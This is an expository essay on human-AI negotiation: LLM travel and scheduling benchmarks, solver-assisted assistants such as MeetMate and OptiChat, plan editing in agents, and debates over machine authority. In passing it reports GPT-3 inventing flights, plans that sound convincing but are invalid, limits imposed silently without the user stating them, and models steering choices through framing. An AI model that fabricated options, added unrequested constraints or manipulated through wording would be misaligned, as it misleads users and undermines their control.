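Lin, Tomlin and colleagues built tests that divide knowledge much as the case for negotiation does. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe three tasks:

- **City planning.** The assistant has a database of restaurants, parks and museums. The user has a budget and ten likes and dislikes. Together they choose three places to visit.
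- **Flights.** The assistant finds flights for two people who can't talk to each other but want to arrive at about the same time. Only the travellers know their private appointments and which meetings they could miss.
- **Reviewers.** Two conference organisers match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each sees about 40% of the scores for how well a reviewer suits a paper.

In the city task, users know only whether each preference is mild or strong, but they see a score for each proposal, like people who can't state a utility function but can judge a concrete plan. The final score for the city and flight tasks is

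(value of the agreed plan − value of the worst plan) / (value of the best plan − value of the worst plan).

If the best plan is worth 20 points and the worst −10, a plan worth 14 scores 24/30 = 0.8.

Pairs of people had average scores of about 0.9 on the city and reviewer tasks and nearly 1 on flights. OpenAI's GPT-3 played the assistant in 77 conversations with 13 people. These conversations were longer but led to lower scores. GPT-3's questions were vague, such as whether the user had any other preferences. Its messages also included made-up flights and failed to account for users' repeated statements that they couldn't fly on a Friday.

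Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-3 conversations between two people that were complete except for the final proposal. On the city task, its proposals were still much worse than the people's. It also failed on the reviewer task, which has 8! = 40,320 possible matchings. Since the talking was already done, much of the problem was calculation, which a solver can do.

### Travel planning in 2026

Newer models do much better at this kind of task, but they still lose track of what the person wants. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in 153 conversations with simulated travellers. At each turn, the model had to write a minute-by-minute itinerary, ask a question or report that no solution existed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best overall.

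| Score from 0 to 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right kind of reply | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Carried out the latest request | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Kept to earlier requests | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Itinerary was feasible | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Met explicit requirements | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Matched the traveller's other preferences | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The last three rows cover only the turns in which the model was right to offer an itinerary and did so. The models could read a profile of each traveller, so the low score for other preferences doesn't come from a failure to ask. Pace was the worst problem. By the researchers' rules, 99% of Gemini's itineraries were too dense, had too little rest or left too little time between activities. These rules may be too strict, since almost every plan failed them, but a separate panel of language models that scored the trips from the traveller's point of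 view also rated them as tiring.

Forgetting is a more serious weakness for negotiation, because people need to rely on what they have already settled. When requirements built up over four turns, Gemini's score for keeping to earlier requests fell to 0.71. In the longest type of conversation, its score for carrying out the latest request fell to 0.41 after an ambiguous third message. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores reflect what models could do in the first half of 2026.

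Planning for groups is harder still. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 trips for groups of two to six simulated travellers. Each traveller has private preferences and usually reveals them only when the model asks. If two travellers disagree, the model can split the group for part of the trip or ask one of them to compromise. This is close to negotiation, but the model presents only one final plan, so the travellers cannot object to it.

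DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, and none of the other eight models discovered more than 31%. No model produced a valid plan more than 12% of the time, partly because a valid plan had to pass nine separate checks. A model that passed each check 79% of the time would pass all nine only 0.79⁹ = 12% of the time, if the checks were independent. But a single failure, such as a missing train, can still make an itinerary unusable.

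A smooth conversation did not mean that the plan would work. A language model that judged the conversations gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a score of 85 out of 100, but only 1% of GPT-5.1's plans were valid. A person who chats with such an assistant could easily be satisfied with a plan for a trip that they couldn't take.

Trips for one person are easier. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) introduced a test that includes unstated preferences and impossible requests, and Cheng and colleagues report that the best models score nearly 80% on it. They also report that methods that use a solver pass more than 97% of TravelPlanner, an older test in which the traveller gives all the requirements at the start. Finding a feasible trip is therefore largely solved once the requirements are clear.

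How well a language model finds feasible solutions without a solver can depend on how the problem is worded. *SCHEDBench* (2026) gives models scheduling problems in several versions, some of which rename the people or machines, rephrase the sentences and reorder the constraints. GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule 84% of the time on one version and 56% on another. Rewording a problem doesn't change which schedules are feasible, and it wouldn't affect a solver given the same constraints.

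### From a sentence to a counter-offer

MeetMate, a program for scheduling meetings, shows how a language model and a solver can share the work. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) first asked 64 employees of a technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled. The employees left out the meeting's length in 57% of the requests they wrote as if to a chatbot. Their calendars also lacked much of the information that mattered for scheduling, such as when they had to collect a child.

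Suppose an organiser wants a one-hour meeting and writes: "I need Jennifer there. It should be in the afternoon, and Anton should come if possible." MeetMate handles the request in four steps:

1. The language model splits the message into constraints and ranks them by importance, using clues such as "need" and "if possible".
2. It checks whether it has the data for each constraint, then writes a short piece of code that tests whether a given time satisfies it.
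3. The solver adds up the weights of the constraints that each possible time satisfies, and picks the time with the highest total.
4. The language model presents that time with a sentence on its advantages and drawbacks.

The weights make each constraint count for more than all the lower ones combined. With three constraints, they could be 4, 2 and 1.

| Constraint | Weight | 11:30 to 12:30 | 2:00 to 3:00 |
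|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer can attend | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| In the afternoon | 2 | No | Yes |
| Anton can attend | 1 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 5 | 6 |

MeetMate should therefore offer 2:00 and mention that Anton can't come. The organiser can accept, or reply that Anton matters more than the time of day, in which case the program changes the ranking and searches again.

Even a solver that works correctly can choose the wrong meeting if the language model mistranslates the user's request. In Lawless and colleagues' user study, the language model once wrote code that counted a meeting as in the afternoon if it ended at noon or later, although the user meant a start after 1:00. With that code, the 11:30 meeting would satisfy all three constraints and score 7, so the solver would choose it. The language model could also overlook "if possible" and rank Anton above the afternoon. The 11:30 meeting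 would then score 4 + 2 = 6 and the 2:00 meeting 4 + 1 = 5, so the solver would again choose 11:30.

The organiser can't tell from the offer alone which mistake occurred. The explanation would help, because it would describe 11:30 as an afternoon meeting after the first mistake and as a morning meeting after the second. But three of the study's ten participants missed the explanations.

A third kind of error occurs when the program lacks information and doesn't prompt the user for it. If the organiser hadn't given the length of the meeting, a program that defaulted to 30 minutes without telling them might offer a slot that was too short. MeetMate avoids this by collecting the length and the list of attendees in a form before the chat begins, but this works only for needs that the designer can foresee.

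### How well did MeetMate work?

Lawless and colleagues tested the code on preferences from the diaries. Of the pieces of code GPT-4 wrote, 97% ran. Of the meeting times the code accepted, 96% satisfied the preference, and the code found 94% of the times that should have qualified. The check for missing data was less accurate, at about 80%. For instance, the program rejected a request to meet between 2:00 and 3:00 "because its sunny in Seattle" for lack of weather data, although it needed only the hours.

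The ten participants in the user study encountered 14 such errors while using a version with GPT-3. Six were faulty code, such as a reversed inequality that turned "after 11" into "before 11". Because participants couldn't see the code, they struggled to work out what had gone wrong. When a reversed inequality made the program mishandle a request to meet within 24 hours, one person invented a different explanation for its behaviour. Another participant rewrote the same preference four ways.

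Participants also wanted more negotiation than MeetMate offered. One wanted to know why the program wouldn't schedule a meeting on the 6th. Another suggested that it ask whether the date was flexible if the requested day had no available time. MeetMate's solver can drop any constraint, so it can always suggest a time, but the program doesn't ask the organiser which constraint to drop.

Lawless and colleagues say the study confirms that people construct their preferences during the exchange, but their examples are less clear. One participant insisted on the first available time, then turned down a meeting at 5:00 or later after a day that had started at 7:00. This person probably disliked late meetings before the study and hadn't thought to mention it.

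Later programs apply similar ideas to other tasks. In Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues' *LAPPI* (2025), a language model helps people turn vague wishes for a trip into a list of candidate places, a score for each and a set of constraints, then passes these to a solver. In a user study, the resulting plans were better than those from a conventional method or from prompting a language model. *PEARL* (2026) trains a language model to work out the user's priorities as it deals with a long series of calendar conflicts. Its average error rate was 55% lower than that of the best alternative. An assistant that learns from past choices can ask fewer questions, but it may misjudge the user's priorities in an unusual week, such as one when their child is ill.

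### When the solver finds no solution

MeetMate's constraints can all be relaxed, but many industrial models have limits that can't all be met at once. OptiChat lets people without mathematical training ask about such a model in ordinary language. An expert must already have written the model, so the language model doesn't have to. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) introduced OptiChat for models with no solution. In *OptiChat* (2025), Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues extended it to questions about solutions, such as why the plan doesn't use a particular supplier.

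When a model has no solution, OptiChat uses the solver to find a minimal conflict, as Yu and Williams's program does for schedules. The user then says which limits could change. In an example from the paper, a user asks how far the maximum production capacities would have to rise. The language model identifies the kind of question and the limits it concerns, and the solver finds the smallest total increase that makes the model solvable. OptiChat answers that the first facility needs at least 50 more units of capacity. The user might reply that the facility has no room for another machine and ask about lowering the orders instead. The user's choice matters because the smallest change is not always practical. A chemical plant may be unable to improve a reaction but able to persuade a customer to accept a purity below 99%. According to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems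 Using Large Language Models* (2025), most existing methods look for the smallest change and often overlook what the user prefers.

Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 optimization models. With OpenAI's o3, it answered 89% correctly, including 90% of the questions about how to make an impossible model feasible. When they removed the ready-made functions that call the solver, so that the language model had to write all the code itself, accuracy on the questions about impossible models fell to 33% for o3 and to zero for GPT-4.1. The functions clearly accounted for much of the accuracy on these questions, though the gap is probably smaller now because language models have become much better at writing code.

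The stronger model, o3, got fewer questions wrong than GPT-4.1 (11% against 16%), but a larger share of its errors were errors of logic (65% against 22%), in which the program ran but answered something other than what the user meant. Over 172 questions, errors of logic rose from about 6 with GPT-4.1 to 12 with o3, while other errors fell from about 21 to 7. The numbers are small, but the shift is a concern for users, who notice when a program crashes but may not notice when it answers the wrong question.

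### Does a longer conversation help?

The best evidence from 2026 that conversation improves the result comes from a simulation. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) simplifies a real problem in San Francisco, where the school district wanted to change school start times. Ten schools can each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. The district wants to spread students across the three times, so it needs fewer buses, and to change current times as little as possible. Parents and head teachers also care about their own school.

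In nearly 3,500 conversations, one language model played a stakeholder, such as a parent or head teacher, with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. A second model, with access to a solver, tried to find a schedule the stakeholder would like. The second model found the stakeholder's best schedule in 65% of full conversations, compared with 17% after a single exchange, even when the stakeholder tried to give all the relevant information at once.

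The hidden formulas never changed, so this improvement can't have come from stakeholders forming new preferences. Repeated exchange can therefore help even people who know what they want but can't put it into numbers. The comparison favours conversation, though, because the researchers told the simulated stakeholders to talk like ordinary people and not reveal their formulas, so a single message couldn't contain everything the solver needed.

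Drossman and colleagues also compared four designs for the assistant. They ranged from a general chatbot that wrote its own code from scratch to an assistant that had a detailed description of the problem and could change the scheduling model only through four tested tools. These tools could, for instance, fix or forbid a school's start time or limit how many students start together. Assistants built for the problem found better schedules in fewer exchanges than the general chatbot, which sometimes made modelling errors without warning. Their advantage was smaller with GPT-5 than with GPT-3.5, so a general chatbot may eventually do as well without the extra engineering.

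The tested tools prevent faulty code, but they can turn a preference into a strict limit. If a parent would mildly prefer a later start at one school, the assistant cannot record that preference and can only require a time or forbid one. Forbidding 7:50 for that school removes 19,683 schedules, a third of the total, including some that the parent might have accepted in return for fewer changes elsewhere. The parent never stated this limit and might never learn of it. A careful assistant would ask, "Would you accept 7:50 if every other school kept roughly its current time?"

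Knowing when to ask is a separate skill. Ceyhan describes OR-Clarify, a 2026 benchmark that tests which questions a program asks before it builds a model, when it stops asking, and whether it silently assumes rules that nobody gave it. *SAILOR* (2026) tests a program that asks for missing numbers, with a simulated user who always gives the exact value. On the ComplexLP problem set, the program reached the right result 46% of the time when the description was complete and 27% when it had to ask for some of the numbers. Its questions could correct a wrong number but not a wrong model structure. For example, if the program has left out the rule that a driver needs a break, asking for the exact length of the shift won't add it.

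### Editing a plan before the work starts

Many language-model agents now carry out tasks, such as using websites or changing files, as well as give advice. Some show the user a plan first. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the agent writes its plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a chat, and the agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. The designers expect the time spent on planning to save time later, particularly when the original request was ambiguous. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied a similar arrangement for everyday tasks and let users add, rewrite or split steps.

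In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people each used a spreadsheet-building agent both with and without a stage for making such a plan. Planning changed how they exchanged information with the agent and improved their view of the collaboration. Microsoft used the findings in designing Plan Mode for its Excel Copilot.

The way people can edit a plan may also matter. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes an experiment with two similar-looking versions of a planning program. In one, people can only make general comments and small edits. In the other, they can also comment on a chosen part of the plan and rearrange its structure. If someone makes a general comment such as "make it cheaper", the agent has to guess which step to change, whereas a comment attached to the hotel step identifies the step.

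Accepting a plan before the agent acts corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so by itself it is still supervision. Being able to edit the plan gives the person more influence but doesn't require the agent to report what problems an edit would cause. Suppose an agent plans to clean a customer list by deleting every row without an email address, and the user adds a step to post a letter to all customers. To negotiate, the agent would have to reply that the deletion would remove 300 customers who have only a postal address, and propose keeping them. It would therefore have to check the plan against the data before asking the user to accept it.

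## Should the machine be an equal partner?

Negotiation needs a machine that contributes knowledge the person lacks and can raise a problem unasked, but it doesn't need one with the same authority as the person. The word "equal" hides this difference, because it can refer to contribution, initiative or authority. For the captain choosing a ferry route, the three come to this:

| Equality of | Meaning on the ferry | Does negotiation need it? |
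|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Each side supplies knowledge that the other lacks | Yes |
| Initiative | Either side can open the exchange, object to a proposal or reopen the goal | Yes |
| Authority | Neither side can overrule the other | No |

Even if the captain makes the final choice, a computer can change the outcome by reporting that a route would drain the battery. A captain who picks a route that meets its constraints has not overruled the computer. Authority becomes an issue when the machine ranks the feasible options, as Rothfuß's car does, or enforces limits that someone could have set differently.

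### Automation as a team player

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) made the case for partnership in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*. They start from how people work together. Members of a team enter into what they call a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. Keeping to it usually means that someone relaxes a short-term goal of their own for the sake of the team's. In paraphrase, an automated team member would have to:

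1. enter into such an agreement;
2. model what the others intend and are doing;
3. be predictable, and predict the others;
4. take direction;
5. show its status and intentions;
6. interpret the others' signals;
7. negotiate over goals;
8. treat every plan as provisional and open to discussion;
9. help direct the team's attention;
10. keep down the cost of coordinating.

In their seventh challenge, Klein and colleagues object to planning programs that take a set of goals and return a complete plan, as if the plan covered every situation. When the situation changes, the machine should show which goals it is pursuing and which it could pursue instead, so that people can help choose between them.

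In their example, automation compensates for ice on an aircraft's wings without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared. They couldn't have asked about the ice earlier because they didn't know about it, so it matters that the automation can raise a problem unprompted. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but it tends to go off too early or too late.

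None of this requires equal authority. Klein and colleagues want people to be able to tighten a machine's limits at any time, and machines to conform to operators' needs rather than the reverse. At best, they expected machines to become team members in the way that "a young child or a novice" can be. Part of that comparison is out of date, since language models handle nuance far better than the programs of 2004. But the travel-planning models that lost track of earlier requests would still fail the first challenge, because a partner has to keep its agreements.

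Klein and colleagues also point out that a machine that adapts more may become less predictable. The Karlsruhe car has this problem because it adjusted how stubbornly it negotiated with each driver. A driver who had learned how long the car usually held out could find it holding out longer.

### Dependence instead of levels

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turns these ideas into a method for engineers. Johnson and colleagues object to the usual approach of dividing the work into tasks and assigning each to the person or the machine. The better choice can change with the situation. Some systems therefore reassign tasks or change the level of automation while they run, but then the designer has to work out what to change, when, and how the change will affect everything else. Assigning tasks also leaves out the work that person and machine do jointly, which Johnson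 and colleagues consider the heart of collaboration.

Johnson and colleagues propose instead to analyse how the human and the machine depend on each other. A dependence is hard if one can't do the job without the other's help, and soft if help would only make the result better, as when one tells the other that it has started to rain. The researchers suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage soft dependence.

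The designer lists the parts of a job, rates how well one side could perform each part, and rates how much the other side could help. For the ferry, part of such a table might look like this:

| Part of the job | Computer performs | Captain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate each route's time and energy | Can do it alone | Can't help |
| Check that a route is clear | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make it more reliable |
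| Choose a route | Can rule out dominated routes, but not choose among the rest | Must supply the preference |

A single level of automation would describe all three rows with one number. The table shows that the captain needs to be able to correct the map as well as state preferences. The designer then fills in a second table with the roles reversed.

For each dependence worth supporting, the designer decides what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues note that the fourth of the ten challenges covers only machines taking direction, and they add the converse, machines directing people. They count a warning that changes what a person does as direction, so a computer can direct a captain without the power to command. They describe goal negotiation as a kind of mutual direction.

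They design for both partners in the same way but don't assume that both have the same abilities. One of their examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The person depends on the dog to find a safe path, which in turn makes the dog depend on the person to say where to go. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command that would lead into traffic, but people don't conclude from this that the dog and its owner have equal authority.

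To support the method, Johnson and colleagues cite their results in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams competed at three tasks. A contest like this tests whole teams, so it can't separate the benefit of the design method from the skill of the programmers.

### Computers as tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued against machine partners for decades. Shneiderman (2021) recalls public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know the user's interests, while he wanted software that users could understand and control.

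Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the term "co-active partners" and cites Johnson and colleagues by name. But he shares their dislike of the ten levels. His complaint is that Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, so that more of one must mean less of the other. He plots them on separate axes, and illustrates the four combinations with devices that give pain medicine after surgery:

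| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed safety limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device works out a suitable dose and explains its limits |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The device decides when and how much to give |

Designers should usually aim for the top right. Digital cameras are already there, because they set focus and exposure automatically while the user decides what picture to take.

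The framework has no way to measure control, and Shneiderman lists this as a task for future research. In his own example, the patient with the most advanced device decides when to ask for medicine but has less say over the dose than the patient with the simple trigger. Whether this is still "high" control depends on which decision matters more to the patient.

In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman adds that thinking of a machine as a teammate tempts designers to make it imitate people. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its video images to the operators in text messages, when they would have learned more from a photo in less time. Designers who replace an air traffic controller's display with a chatbot could make the same mistake.

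A computer that reports limits, proposes alternatives and leaves the choice to the person would fit in the top right corner of Shneiderman's framework, where human control and automation are both high. His remaining disagreement with Klein and Johnson is about initiative. He wants computers to be predictable and users to choose which actions to carry out, and a program that reopens a settled goal is closer to Maes's agents than to a camera. But he also approves of collision avoidance systems that slow a car without being asked, so he can't object to machine initiative in general.

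Much of the current dispute is about the word "teammate". Hoffa reports in *Teammate or tool?* that Asana and Microsoft present their AI agents as teammates, but *What's in a Name?* (2026) warns that use of the term has outpaced the evidence for it. According to the review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), defenders of the term reply that critics confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) adds that team members, even in human teams, need not be equal in capability, responsibility or authority.

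*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, suggests classifying studies by who has control and who is responsible, rather than by the "team" label. Of the 27 records in which one person kept the final decision, 18 described results in terms of individuals, while 23 of the 29 in which a team shared responsibility described them in terms of the team. An experiment in which an AI advises a person in charge is therefore poor evidence about machines with equal authority, even if it calls the AI a "teammate".

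### Who answers for the result?

Shneiderman's main reason for keeping people in charge is that no legal system holds a computer liable. If the captain and the computer agree on a route and the ferry runs out of power in the middle of the bay, a court can question the captain, the ferry company and the software's maker.

The computer also has no stake in the outcome. Unless its designer added a penalty for delay, as Rothfuß did, a machine with equal authority could always refuse each compromise until the person gave in. The machine has no reason to hide a good route, but its maker might, for instance if the maker also sold electricity at one of the docks.

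Two papers from 2026 strengthen the objection about responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports that people shift responsibility from the AI to its human partner in morally ambiguous cases, because they see the AI as lacking autonomy. *From Tool to Agent*, based on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, describes workers who remain responsible for outcomes that an AI system now has the authority to decide. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is. But if both findings hold more widely, a captain who shared authority equally with a computer would still receive nearly all the blame.

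This is a good reason to withhold authority from machines, but not to stop them from taking initiative. A junior officer can warn the captain about a sandbank without being answerable for the voyage. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) recommends a similar relation for the military, modelled on the one between soldiers and the dogs they handle. Human handlers would treat the AI system as a partner but stay in charge and bear the responsibility. The proposal is awkward because handlers should view the system as an agent while understanding that it isn't one.

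### Limits contain values

One objection to dividing the knowledge between computer and person is that many limits already contain someone's judgement about what is wanted.

Suppose the ferry's battery holds 80 kWh and the company requires a 20% reserve, leaving 64 kWh for the crossing. Route A is physically impossible because it needs 90 kWh, while Route B needs 70 kWh, which is possible but against the rules. A computer that reports both as "infeasible" presents the company's view of acceptable risk as a fact about the battery.

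Route C needs 62 kWh on average. If the figure is normally distributed from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 kWh, the ferry will use more than 64 kWh on about 16% of crossings. A program will list C as feasible if it tolerates a 20% risk of dipping into the reserve, but not if it tolerates only 5%. Somebody chose that limit, as well as the scale that determines which route is "nearest" to a request.

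The best reply is that the computer can show where each limit comes from and who may change it. The captain has to accept the battery's size, but can ask the company about the reserve and can correct the estimate for C after a week of calm weather. Feasibility then does not have to be purely factual, as long as the person can see which parts are not.

Some limits should not be negotiable by the person they restrict. The pain devices that Shneiderman describes typically lock for 6 to 10 minutes after each dose. A 6-minute lock allows about ten doses an hour and a 10-minute lock about six, so choosing between them means weighing pain against the danger of an overdose. A doctor should be able to change the lock time, but a patient in severe pain should not be able to negotiate an extra dose. The device can still explain the limit, as Shneiderman's preferred version does.

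### Who describes the options?

Another objection is that whoever describes the options can steer the choice. Route C takes 6 minutes longer than route B and saves 8 kWh. A computer could report that C uses 11% less energy, or that it takes 24% longer. Both statements are true, but a captain who hears only one may choose differently depending on which one it is. The computer could also leave out route D or make the opening suggestion. In the flight-planning study, the computer's opening suggestion may have drawn some pilots towards a poor route.

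Language models make this concern more pressing. Xu (2026) warns in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* that generative AI can shape people's choices through subtle framing. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for decision support, describes a "fluency trap" that often raises trust without improving decisions.

Keeping final authority gives the captain little protection, because the captain still relies on the computer's description of the options. The objection also applies to supervision for the same reason. At level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer narrows the options to a few, and a supervisor may never learn what it removed. But negotiation involves more messages, which give the computer more opportunities to influence the person. A program that learns how a person concedes could also learn which wording persuades them.

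Designers can limit steering without removing it. They can have the captain make a request before seeing any offer, and show the whole Pareto set when it is as small as four routes. They can also keep a record of each crossing. Shneiderman wants every robot to carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, mainly for reviewing accidents and near misses, but the same record could expose steering. An inspector with records of a thousand crossings could see that a program favours routes past a certain dock, which a captain couldn't tell from one crossing.

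### Deadlock and emergencies

Equal authority gives no rule for what happens when the human and the machine can't agree. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its pilot and autopilot worked against each other. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) explains that the pilot had unintentionally put the autopilot into the mode for abandoning a landing, which makes the aircraft climb. The pilot then decided to land but didn't cancel the mode correctly. The autopilot treated the pilot's push towards the ground as a disturbance and countered it, so the pilot pushed harder.

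A clear message that the autopilot was resisting might have ended the conflict. But messages can't guarantee agreement within seconds, so any negotiation under time pressure needs a deadline and a default, like those in the Karlsruhe cars. A default is a form of final authority, because the side it favours can win by waiting. Authority would stay equal only if the two sides took turns or tossed a coin, and few passengers would want a cockpit to use either method.

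The human usually has the final say. Xu accepts that AI can be a collaborator as well as a tool, but only if people keep leadership and ultimate authority. However, according to *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), operators commonly settle a disagreement with automation by ignoring the automation and relying on their own judgement, which wastes useful information when the machine is right. The paper also proposes, as a preliminary theory, that people who see an AI as a tool treat a disagreement as a technical question, while people who see it as humanlike may take it personally. If so, a captain might accept "that route is impossible" more easily from a system that resembles a calculator than from one that resembles a colleague.

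Inagaki argues that human authority can't be the right default in every situation. His main case is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop if the plane is below a critical speed called V1, and otherwise continue the take-off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and act. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

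Suppose V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 5 knots every second. An alert at 80 knots comes 12 seconds before V1, and one at 135 knots comes 1 second before. Suppose false alerts lead the computer to the wrong decision 4% of the time, while the pilot is wrong 1% of the time with 12 seconds to spare and 10% of the time with 1 second. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the pilot should decide at 80 knots and the computer at 135. These error rates are invented, but Inagaki's model, which also lets the harm vary with the situation, leads to the same pattern. The pilot should have authority well below V1, the computer should have it just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate, and in between the choice depends on the circumstances.

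An alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. Inagaki suggested replacing the message "Engine failure", which means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, with a plain "Go" or "Abort". But a pilot who has one second to obey "Abort" has little real authority. In later experiments, Inagaki and colleagues also found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

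The best level of automation can also depend on the goal. Inagaki describes simulations of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6, at which the computer acts unless the operator objects in time, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which it acts and then reports, put the least mental load on the operator. The operators were simulated too, so the results don't show how real operators would cope.

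Shneiderman agrees with Inagaki about the fastest decisions. He accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers leave no time for human control, but he wants them designed and tested extremely carefully. His example of what can go wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system relied on a single sensor. Pilots had no description of the system in their manual and no training in how to override it. Inagaki's argument works only if the computer is more reliable than a hesitating pilot, and one that relies on a single faulty sensor may not be.

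Shifting authority in this way doesn't make the two sides equal, because at any moment one of them is in charge. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions in combat aircraft, for example, first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. The warning leaves no time for negotiation, but people can settle the conditions for a takeover beforehand. A ferry captain and the company could agree, before the ship leaves the dock, how close an obstacle must be before the computer stops the engines.
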